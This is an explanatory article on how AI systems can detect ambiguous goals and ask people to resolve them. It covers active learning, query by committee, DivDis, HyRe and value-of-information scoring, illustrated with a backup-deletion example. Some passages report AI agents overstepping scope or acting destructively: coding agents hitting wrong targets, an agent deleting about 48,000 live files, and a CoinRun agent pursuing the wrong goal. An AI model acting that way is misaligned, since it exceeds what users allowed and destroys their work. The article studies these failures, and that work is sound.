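# Asking people to settle what a goal means when its interpretations disagree

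## Why examples and instructions leave a goal open

People tell machines what they want by giving instructions in words, labeling examples, demonstrating a task, choosing the better of two results, or writing a program that computes a numerical reward. With any of these methods, the information usually fits more than one goal. Someone who asks a machine to delete "old" backups has not said how old, and someone who sorts photographs into two piles may have sorted them by any of a dozen features. A machine that settles on the wrong goal can carry it out competently, and nobody will notice until a case comes up where the intended goal requires something different.

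One response is to keep the competing goals under consideration, look for cases where they differ, and ask the person about those cases. Computer scientists have studied versions of this since at least the early 1990s, under different names. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. In reward learning, it infers a scoring rule from what people do or prefer. In clarification, an assistant based on a language model asks what the user meant before it acts. All three address much the same problem, so one small example can serve for all of them.

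### "Delete the old backups"

An administrator types this to an AI assistant that has access to a company's storage. At least three readings are reasonable:

- H1: delete every backup older than 90 days.
- H2: delete everything except each machine's newest backup.
- H3: delete the backups of machines that the company has retired.

Each of these is a goal hypothesis, meaning one candidate account of what the person wants. Say that the assistant gives H1 a probability of 0.5, H2 0.3 and H3 0.2 (invented numbers, but they will do). Here are the verdicts on six backups, each from a different machine:

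| Backup | Age | Newest of its machine? | Machine | H1 (0.5) | H2 (0.3) | H3 (0.2) | Probability that the person wants it deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 days | yes | active | delete | keep | keep | 0.5 |
| B | 10 days | no | active | keep | delete | keep | 0.3 |
| C | 10 days | yes | retired | keep | keep | delete | 0.2 |
| D | 100 days | no | retired | delete | delete | delete | 1 |
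| E | 10 days | yes | active | keep | keep | keep | 0 |
| F | 100 days | no | active | delete | delete | keep | 0.8 |

An instruction or a set of data is underspecified when it fits two or more goal hypotheses equally well. The administrator's words fit all three, even if experience makes one of them more likely. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the user intends the agent to do. By this definition, the administrator's sentence would be clear in a company with a written 90-day rule.

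*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents, programs that run commands and change files on a user's behalf, on innocent but underspecified administrative requests. Across agents and models, some actions affected the wrong target or went beyond the scope the user intended.

The version space is the set of goal hypotheses still consistent with everything the person has said or shown. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, describes a program that learns which news articles a user reads. The program considers only rules that join simple conditions with "and". After five examples, two rules remain: the user reads anything about crime, or the user reads crime stories that are not local. Their predictions differ only for local crime stories, so only such a story can decide between them.

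Cases like that one make up the disagreement region, the cases on which at least two hypotheses in the version space give different verdicts. For a version space V,

DIS(V) = { x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in V }.

The rules in V disagree about backups A, B, C and F. They agree about D and E, so asking about those two would waste the administrator's time. *Activized Learning* (2011) explains that if the true rule is in V and every rule in V gives the same answer for a case, the program can already infer that answer.

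A query is any request to the person for information about the goal, whether a label for one case, a comparison, a demonstration or a question in words. Each answer shifts the probabilities by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old one, times the chance of that answer if the hypothesis were true:

P(H | answer) ∝ P(H) × P(answer | H).

Suppose the assistant asks about F and the administrator replies "delete it". If such replies are always reliable, this rules out H3. H1 and H2 keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities rise to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A reply of "keep it" would leave only H3.

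Real assistants face far more than three possible readings of a sentence, too many to list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rule, but has a language model propose a handful of possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation so far.

All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true goal is among the hypotheses considered. Suppose the administrator wants backups older than 90 days deleted, except those the legal department has put on hold, and none of the six is on hold. Every truthful answer about the six would support H1. The assistant would become certain of H1, which is wrong, and the error would surface only when it reached a backup on hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its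 *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic, because the actual universe is too big to be one of the learner's hypotheses.

Allowing every possible rule does not solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that a learner could then conclude nothing about cases it has not seen, because every possible verdict on a new case follows from some rule that fits the examples. The learner would have to ask about every new case.

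### The tank story and its better-documented relatives

Writers often use a story about tanks to show the trouble with learning from examples. In the version Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI survey of research problems, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. All the pictures of Soviet tanks turned out to have been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network was responding to brightness.

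The tank story is best taken as a parable. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives a different version, with woods that do or don't contain hidden tanks. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) traces the woods version to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls it a "legend" and cites no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats the story without the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the kind of tank and the weather, and finds no primary source for any of them.

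The most likely source of the story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email that *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces, Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one appears to have confirmed this. The project he probably heard about seems to have removed overall brightness from its images, so his suspicion may well have been wrong.

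This failure happens in practice. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, researchers trained a classifier to recognise disease from medical scans, using data in which illness was correlated with the scanner used. Its performance dropped sharply on test scans without this correlation. A classifier trained on data without the correlation performed consistently.

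The best-known case in which a machine learns a goal, and not just a category, comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent missed it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made this failure rarer. Those levels come from the disagreement region of the two goals, so they helped distinguish one goal from the other, as a well-chosen query would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, its term for a system drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data.

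Researchers usually write goals of this sort as a reward function, a rule that scores states or behaviours by how well they serve the goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as the reward functions consistent with what the trained agent does in the situations it met during training. This set is in effect a version space of reward functions. For CoinRun, it includes some that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

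More data of the same kind need not shrink that set. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviors are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. A million more levels with the coin at the end would still be consistent with both goals.

Human feedback has similar gaps. If a person prefers one behaviour to another, that rules out the reward functions under which the rejected behaviour scores higher, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats all the others as still possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Some of that ambiguity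 is harmless, since doubling every score changes no decision, but it is dangerous when it would change the machine's behaviour in situations its training didn't cover.

### The problem as MIRI posed it in 2016

Taylor and colleagues framed this as a research problem, which they called inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted a way to train systems that detect cases "highly under-determined from the training data", report them, and query the user "only when necessary". Given the tank photographs, such a system would detect that it had no picture of a Soviet tank under cloud and request clarification. A normally trained neural network fits one rule and applies it, often with far too much confidence. Taylor and colleagues thought active learning, whose algorithms detect disagreement among plausible hypotheses, was closer to what they wanted, but that its assumptions were much too strong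 for rich hypotheses and a changing world.

It is hard for a system to ask people questions only when necessary. Soares pictured a system that learns what to value from labelled examples of happy and suffering people. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. To a human, the brains obviously matter more than the wind, but the system can't learn that from the labels alone.

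A program can also ask many questions that all assume the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines a tank classifier that has settled on brightness and asks the user where the boundary lies, using images of random pixels at middling brightness. The confused user labels them all "not tanks", and the program concludes that tanks require quite strong sunshine, without ever considering that the user might mean the vehicles. It would be more useful to ask the user which of several possible categories they meant.

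One commenter on the page objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what the human would say, so the real difficulty is getting the machine to care. For the tanks, this seems right today, because a current language model that was shown the photographs and told that the army supplied them would very likely guess "tanks". The objection is weaker for the backups, where a competent human colleague would also hesitate.

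### Missing facts and mistaken answers

Some doubts about how to act are unrelated to the goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use separate symbols for the user's intent, the state of the world, and the way a user with a given intent answers. Doubts about these call for different remedies, so they are worth distinguishing in ordinary speech too.

The assistant may be certain that the administrator means H3 and still not know which machines the company has retired. It can find that out from an inventory, but not by discussing the word "old". *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) calls uncertainty about what someone asked "denotational" and uncertainty about the answer "epistemic", and notes that a system may face either or both.

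A factual mistake by the agent Claude Code made the news in September 2026. *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that a developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files. While cleaning up, the agent took them for ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. This is the developer's own account. If it is accurate, the goal was clear, and asking about it would have told the agent nothing new.

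The administrator may also click "keep" on backup F by accident. If the assistant eliminates every hypothesis that conflicts with an answer, it permanently rules out H1 and H2, even though one of them may be correct. If it instead uses probabilities and allows for a wrong answer one time in ten, "keep" on F raises H3 from 0.2 to about 0.69 and leaves H1 at 0.19 and H2 at 0.12, so later answers can still raise them. Asking the same question again also helps, provided the mistakes are random.

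### What the assistant could do without asking

Queries cost the person time and attention, so asking has to beat some cheaper policies.

The assistant could pick the most likely reading, H1, and delete A, D and F. That would be right half the time, but if the administrator meant H2, the assistant would have destroyed the newest copy of a machine still in use.

It could average over the readings and delete whatever the administrator more likely than not wants gone. That removes D and F, which matches none of H1, H2 and H3. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong deletion is nine times as bad as a wrong keep, deleting an item makes sense only when the probability that the administrator wants it gone is above 0.9, so F stays as well.

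The assistant could instead act only where all the readings agree, and delete only D. "Knows what it knows" learning starts from this policy and adds a query for each disputed case. Without the queries, the assistant won't delete anything the administrator wanted to keep if one of the three readings is right, but it will leave the job unfinished under all three.

Weighting the mistakes by the probabilities of the readings gives these averages over the six backups:

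| Policy | Deletes | Expected wrong deletions | Expected wrong keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest reading | A, D, F | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average, equal costs | D, F | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Only where all agree | D | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ask which reading, and get a true answer | depends on the answer | 0 | 0 |

The last row requires one interruption, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct an assistant after it has acted, but a user can't easily undo the deletion of a backup.

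## Disagreement between interpretations as a signal to ask

An assistant that tracks several readings of an instruction needs a rule for when to interrupt. The obvious rule is to ask about any case in the disagreement region, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) called the "region of uncertainty". They built an algorithm on this rule in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, and other researchers now call it CAL, after their initials.

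### Asking only where the surviving rules differ

CAL starts with a supply of unlabelled cases and goes through them one at a time:

1. Take the next case and look for two rules that fit all the answers so far but give it different labels.
2. If there are two such rules, ask the person for the label, and drop every rule that conflicts with the answer.
3. If there are none, don't ask. All the remaining rules give the same label, so the program can fill it in.

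Suppose the assistant goes through the backups from A to F, and the administrator means H2 (delete everything except each machine's newest backup). The readings differ on A, so the assistant asks, and the answer "keep" eliminates H1. H2 and H3 differ on B, so it asks again, and the answer "delete" eliminates H3. Only H2 remains, so the assistant can work out without asking that it should keep C and E and delete D and F. If the administrator had meant H1, the first answer would have eliminated both H2 and H3.

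Cohn and colleagues measure the disagreement region by α, the probability that a randomly drawn case falls inside it. If the true rule is among those considered, no surviving rule can be wrong more often than α. But α is also the probability that labelling a random case will eliminate any rule. When α has shrunk to 0.01, 99 out of 100 random labels are wasted, while each of CAL's questions still eliminates at least one rule. This matters most where cases are plentiful but labelling them is slow work, as with recorded speech.

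CAL does not look for the best question. *Activized Learning* explains that researchers call such methods "mellow" because they never ask for a label they could infer but treat all disputed cases alike.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky had proposed a more selective method in *Query by Committee* (1992). It draws a committee, an even number of rules chosen at random from the version space, and searches the unlabelled cases for one that half the committee labels positive and half negative. It asks the person about that case, then draws a new committee from the rules that survive the answer. The committee provides an estimate of how a question divides the version space, which nobody can calculate directly for most interesting models. If a large committee splits evenly, the version space probably does too, and either answer will eliminate about half of it.

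In the backups example, suppose the assistant draws a committee of two readings according to their probabilities. The two will disagree about A 50% of the time, about B 42% of the time, about C or F 32% of the time, and never about D or E. The amount of disagreement therefore gives a ranking, whereas CAL gives only a yes or no.

Seung and colleagues tried the method on the game of high-low, in which the program finds a secret number between 0 and 1 by asking whether the number is above or below a guess. An ideal committee always guesses the middle of the remaining interval, so ten questions shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. Random guesses do much worse, because most of them soon land outside the interval. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that even a committee of two makes errors fall exponentially,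 as long as each question yields some minimum amount of information.

As the program improves, disputed cases become rarer, so the search for the next one takes longer. Both methods assume that the person never answers wrongly and that the true rule is in the version space.

### The edge of one idea, or two different ideas

The version space matters more than the choice between these two algorithms. Suppose every rule in it has the form "a picture shows a tank if it is brighter than x", with a different x for each rule. This is the high-low game again, with brightness. The training photographs leave a gap between the brightest cloudy picture and the dimmest sunny one, and the program asks about pictures in the gap.

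The tank classifier that asked about random pixels was in this position. Each answer of "not tanks" raises x, and if the program always asks about the middle of the gap, ten answers will locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the gap's width, but the boundary will be for a concept the user never had in mind. A picture of a tank under cloud would expose the mistake, but the program won't ask about it, because all of its brightness rules agree that a dark picture contains no tank.

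Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the MIRI survey, used this case to distinguish finding the exact boundary of a concept, assuming the basic idea is right, from noticing that the person could have meant more than one idea. These tasks are easy to confuse, and an assistant can confuse them when handling backups. If it assumes that "old" means "above some age", it might ask about copies that are 60, 90 and then 120 days old. If the administrator meant H2, and each copy is the newest from its machine, the answer will be "keep" every time, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that the age limit is at least 120 days.

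CAL and query by committee can also do the second task if the version space contains rules of both kinds. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner that considers both tank type and brightness. It would generate a picture of an American tank in sunshine, which the training photographs lack, or more realistically pick one from a large collection. Labeling that one picture "American" would eliminate the brightness rule. In a Bayesian variant they describe, the program has a variable for how much light matters to the label, so its uncertainty is especially high for pictures whose label depends on that variable. They add that "the trick is having the right variables", which is quite difficult in practice.

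### Why a group of networks can agree on the wrong rule

Because a neural network doesn't come with a list of the rules it might have learned, Cohn and colleagues first tried using a single network's uncertainty. Whenever its output lay between 0.1 and 0.9, on a scale from "no" to "yes", the program counted the case as uncertain and could ask about it. The task was to learn the outline of two separate triangles. In one run, the first random examples missed the right-hand triangle. After ten rounds of questions, the program had put all its effort into the left half. It had never seen a positive example on the right, and the network wrongly classified that half as "no" with high confidence.

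Their remedy was to train two networks to fit the labelled examples while making them disagree elsewhere. One also received a stream of random points marked "no", so that it classified as few points as "yes" as the examples allowed, and the other received random points marked "yes". The program then requested labels for cases on which the two differed. On the triangles, this worked clearly better than choosing examples at random. The gain was smaller on a more realistic problem, judging whether an electrical power system was in a safe state, where one round of requests cut the error from 5.47% to 5.17% with 800 examples. Cohn and colleagues also warned that a large network can represent so many rules that the disagreement region may cover nearly everything until the network has learned the concept well.

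Committees today are more often ensembles, which are several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found that this doesn't give enough variety. They used Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In their version, bird and background always matched in the training pictures, so a network could get them all right by looking at the background alone. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Asking for labels on the pictures the networks disagreed on, and keeping the better network, raised that only to 36.0%.

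Training favours simple features, even from a new random start. If two networks both rely mostly on the background, they'll agree on the wrong label for a water bird on land.

Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) use a small simulation in *Active Learning of Robust Models* to show how this affects which questions get asked. Each case has two features. The label depends only on the first, but in the training data the second nearly always predicts it too. A standard classifier draws a slanted boundary that uses both features. It is confident far from the boundary, including in a large area where it is wrong. A program that asks about the cases nearest the boundary never asks about that area, and spends its questions on cases it was already getting right.

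The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary measures of uncertainty pick out the cases where the true feature and the misleading one conflict. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a 2022 study by Tamkin and colleagues in which they did. An argument by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues may help reconcile the findings. They argue that such cases do have higher uncertainty on average, but that the scores of individual cases are too unreliable to use. So they average the scores over each source of data, such as the country where a photograph was taken, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. For example, photographs from Spain and Portugal may show much the same birds in much the same places, while photographs from Iceland could break the pattern. This method gave better accuracy on the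 worst-served group than the usual methods of choosing questions.

An older approach gives each learner different information. *Selective sampling with redundant views* introduces co-testing, which trains learners on separate sets of attributes and asks about a randomly chosen case on which they disagree. For the backups, one learner might get only the dates and another only the records of which machines are still in use. This guarantees hypotheses of different kinds, but it only works when each set of attributes is enough to learn from.

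### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, trains its hypotheses to disagree. Their running example is a set of pictures in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand. One rule that fits these pictures classifies them by animal, and another by background. If the program finds both rules, one labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

The first stage needs labelled training pictures and also unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier. A single network processes each picture and passes the result to several small output layers, called heads, usually two. Each head f is a hypothesis. Training minimises the loss

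Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

in which λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which makes every head fit the labelled pictures. The second applies to the unlabelled ones:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) ).

Here ŷᵢ is the label that head i predicts, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often the two heads produce each pair of labels with how often they would if their predictions were independent. The result is their mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one head's prediction from the other's.

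Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. If both heads classify by the background, each prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, all four pairs of labels are equally common, and the mutual information is zero. So training pushes the heads to use different features.

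If the heads were simply rewarded for disagreeing as often as possible, one head could output the opposite of another on the unlabelled pictures while using the same feature. The DivDis loss penalises two such heads as heavily as two identical ones, because their mutual information is also one bit. The third term, L_reg, keeps the overall mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, often that of the training data. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

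In the second stage a person chooses between the heads, usually by labelling a few pictures. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ | fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) |,

asks for the labels of the top few (16 by default), and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. People can also label a random selection in advance, which is less efficient because many of the pictures won't be in dispute. Or they can skip the labels and look at a map of which part of a picture each head relies on. In a test where each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, the maps showed one head relying on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could choose from that alone. Asking for a label worked too, and one was enough.

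On the version of Waterbirds on which the ensemble failed, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination. With only 4 labels from the new setting, it beat two methods that had 128, one of which added the labelled pictures to the training set while the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. The comparison isn't quite even, since DivDis had also trained on unlabelled pictures in which birds and backgrounds were mixed, though unlabelled pictures are usually much easier to get than labels. DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in a setting where the misleading pattern had exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, against 81.1% for an earlier method whose designers could tune it with labels for each group.

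### What happens when the unlabelled data are wrong

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that, unlike DivDis, pushes the hypotheses to disagree on as many unlabelled cases as possible. DivDis works best when the misleading rule is right on exactly half of the unlabelled cases, because the two rules are then independent, which is what its loss rewards. D-BAT works best when the misleading rule is wrong on all of them. When these conditions weren't met, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. This is a problem because someone who doesn't yet have the labels can't easily tell how often the misleading rule is right.

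The choice of network also mattered. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and no network was best on both of the datasets tested. Adding hypotheses didn't make up for a poor choice of network. On Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% with two, three, four or five hypotheses. Lee, Yao and Finn found that four heads worked better than two, but on artificial pictures built to contain four separate features.

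Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety among hypotheses guarantees very little by itself. For any n new cases with yes-or-no labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, yet any two agree on at most half of the new cases and none does better than guessing. DivDis finds useful hypotheses because its network is also biased towards rules that happen to make sense to people. If the first stage doesn't find the right hypothesis, asking in the second stage can't recover it.

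### Reweighting hypotheses, and making the answers count

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn later applied the idea to reward models, programs that score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. Such models usually learn from the pooled preferences of many people, who want different things. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, treat these as different valid readings of the same data. Their method, HyRe, attaches up to 100 heads to one reward model and keeps them all. A new user labels a few examples, which the program can choose by looking for disagreement among the heads. Head k then gets the weight

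wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lₖ, for a task of this kind, is the number of the user's examples that the head got wrong. Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so a single slip by the user doesn't eliminate the right one. The researchers also tried a more usual loss, which has no upper limit and so lets one odd example nearly wipe out a head, and it did worse.

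HyRe's gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were modest. The smaller of two models scored 88.4% without HyRe. With HyRe, it scored 86.5% using one labelled example for each kind of task, 88.5% using five, and 89.7% using ten. Weights chosen using the test answers would have scored 93.1%, so the same heads could have performed considerably better than they did with weights based on a few examples.

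HyRe relies on a different fixed, random network added to each head to make the heads differ, whereas DivDis trains its heads to disagree. If HyRe's heads all end up computing the same function, reweighting them changes nothing. HyRe also brought no improvement on four datasets where the difficulty came from a change in the data rather than a difference in taste. The researchers suspect that their heads couldn't produce the behaviour needed there.

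Even a true answer to a good question can be wasted if the network learns little from it. Chew and Wang point out that most active learning programs simply add the new answers to the old training data. Sixteen answers added to the 4,795 training pictures of Waterbirds would make up about a third of one percent of the data. A large network can also memorise them as exceptions and go on using the background for everything else. Chew and Wang's method keeps the answers separate. It takes a training step on the old data, checks how well the result does on the answers, and adjusts the network so that learning from the old data also leads to good performance on the answers. On Waterbirds this raised accuracy for the minority groups by up to 29.9%. DivDis avoids the problem by using the answers only to choose between heads it has already trained.

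### Doing without explicit hypotheses

All of these methods represent ambiguity as disagreement between particular hypotheses, which a person or a program has to supply. Taylor and colleagues suggest instead using a single joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries. The program would then represent uncertainty only about what the person would answer, and wouldn't need hypotheses about the rule behind the answers.

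For the six backups, such a distribution might give probability 0.5 to the administrator wanting exactly A, D and F deleted, 0.3 to B, D and F, and 0.2 to C and D. These sets follow from H1, H2 and H3, but the program could store the probabilities without any concept of age or retired machines. If the administrator then says to keep A, the probability of "delete" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for B and from 0.2 to 0.4 for C, and falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for F. A separate probability for each backup wouldn't allow these updates, because it wouldn't record how the answers depend on each other. Ambiguity would show up as a question whose answer changes the probabilities of many other answers.

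Taylor and colleagues hope that this approach could rely on a weaker assumption than realizability, namely that the distribution has a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture in which one component is good. If the good component has a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture always gives the person's actual answers at least a thousandth of the probability that the good component gives them. On a log scale, the mixture therefore falls behind the good component by at most about ten bits in total, however many questions there are. But a full joint distribution over 300 yes-or-no questions has more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so any real program would have to approximate it, and the guarantee might not hold for the approximation.

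The hypotheses can also agree when all of them are wrong. If backup D were on legal hold, H1, H2 and H3 would all still call for deleting it, and the assistant would do so without asking. Taylor and colleagues would like a learner to notice when none of its hypotheses can model what it sees, and to flag its predictions as doubtful, but the assistant would see no such mismatch before it deleted D.

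## Choosing the most useful question

CAL queries any case on which the surviving rules disagree, and query by committee tries to pick one that splits them evenly. Neither method accounts for how hard a question is to answer or how much harm a wrong guess would do. Later methods score each possible query and choose the highest. The three main scores measure how many hypotheses an answer will remove, how much information it will provide, and how much better the machine will act with the answer.

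### Volume, information and value

Let p(h) be the probability of goal hypothesis h, and P(a | Q, h) the chance that a person who means h will answer query Q with a. The overall chance of that answer is

P(a | Q) = Σₕ p(h) P(a | Q, h).

"Volume" here means total probability. In an update by Bayes' rule, the products p(h) P(a | Q, h) add up to P(a | Q) before the program rescales them to add up to 1. The missing part, 1 − P(a | Q), is the volume that the answer removed. The average over all possible answers is

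V(Q) = 1 − Σₐ P(a | Q)².

A more cautious version uses the smallest volume that any answer could remove.

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the goal, in bits:

IG(Q) = H(h) − Σₐ P(a | Q) H(h | a, Q), where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

H is the entropy, which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The three readings of "delete the old backups" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Suppose the assistant asks about backup A. Half the time the answer is "delete", which leaves only H1 and no uncertainty. Otherwise H2 and H3 remain, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. On average 0.49 bits remain, so the question removes 1 bit of uncertainty on average.

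With reliable answers, the scores for the six backups are:

| Question | Smallest volume removed | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| C or F | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| D or E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Which of the three did you mean?" | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.49 |

The expected volume for each backup matches the chance that a committee of two would disagree, since both are the chance that two randomly drawn readings give different answers. All three scores rank the backups in the same order. The question in the last row can yield more information than any yes-or-no question about a single backup, which can yield at most one bit.

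Value of information depends on what the machine will do with the answer. If cost(d, h) is the harm that decision d does when the person means h, then

VOI(Q) = min_d E[cost(d, h)] − Σₐ P(a | Q) min_d E[cost(d, h) | a].

This is the expected harm of the best decision available now, minus the expected harm of the best decision once the answer is in.

Suppose a wrong deletion carries a loss of 10 and a wrong retention a loss of 1, and the disk holds one backup like A and three like F. Deleting a backup then makes sense only if the probability that it should be deleted is above 10/11, or about 0.91. That probability is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for each F-type backup, so without asking, the system keeps all four, at an expected loss of 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.9.

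If it asks about one of the F-type backups, the answer is "delete" 80% of the time. It can then safely delete all three, and it keeps A at an expected cost of 0.625. If the answer is "keep", only H3 remains and the cost is zero. The average cost is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so the question is worth 2.4.

If the assistant asks about A, half the time the answer is "delete", which proves H1 and lets the assistant delete everything with no loss. If the answer is "keep", A is settled, but the probability that the F-type backups should be deleted is only 0.6. That is too low to delete them, and keeping them has an expected loss of 1.8. The expected loss averaged over the two answers is 0.9, so the question is worth 2.0.

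So asking about A is more informative, but asking about F is more useful because three of the four backups are of type F. If only one backup were of type F, asking about A would be worth 1.0 and asking about F would be worth 0.8. Each question's information gain would be the same on either disk.

The comparison assumes that the assistant can ask only one question. If it can ask more, and each question burdens the administrator by a fixed amount on the same scale, the assistant should start with A when that amount is below 1 and with F when the amount is above 1. A settles everything half the time and F only a fifth of the time, so starting with A saves questions when the assistant plans to keep asking until it is certain.

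Scoring one question at a time can also miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the disk holds only backup A, and the administrator can answer only about B and F. No answer to either question alone would raise the probability for A above 0.91, so each question is worth nothing by itself. But "keep" for B and "delete" for F together prove H1, so the pair is worth 0.5.

### People choosing between two options

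Most research on these scores comes from robotics, where people can't easily label behaviour as right or wrong. Few drivers could rate a lane change with a number, and even experts find it awkward to guide a robot arm with many joints through a task. Researchers therefore often show a person two movements, called trajectories, and ask which is better.

People don't always choose the option that suits them better, least of all when the two are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which also goes by the names logistic, softmax and Boltzmann-rational in this literature. If R is the person's reward function, the chance that they choose x over y is

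P(x over y) = exp(βR(x)) / [exp(βR(x)) + exp(βR(y))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(x) − R(y)])).

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. With β = 1, the person chooses each of two options half the time if their rewards are equal. If the rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

The reward is usually a weighted sum, R(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists measurable features of the trajectory, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and w measures how much the person cares about each. Every possible w is a goal hypothesis. If answers were perfectly reliable, each comparison would divide the space of weights with a plane and rule out every w on one side.

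In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons by the volume each would remove, using the cautious version of the score. Their program computed new pairs of trajectories that obeyed the physics of a simulated car on a road with other traffic, rather than picking from a stock of recordings. It approached the right reward function faster than both methods that didn't choose their questions and methods that chose them without constructing new ones.

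Constructing questions one at a time is slow, and the person answering has to wait. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured average times of 79 to 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. When they instead produced questions in batches of ten, picking from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, the average fell to between 4 and 6 seconds per question.

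But the ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near copies of each other, so asking all ten is wasteful. The best of their fixes starts with 200 high-scoring questions, then repeatedly finds the two most alike and discards the less informative one until ten are left. On an artificial test problem, this method needed more questions than choosing them one at a time, but fewer than choosing at random.

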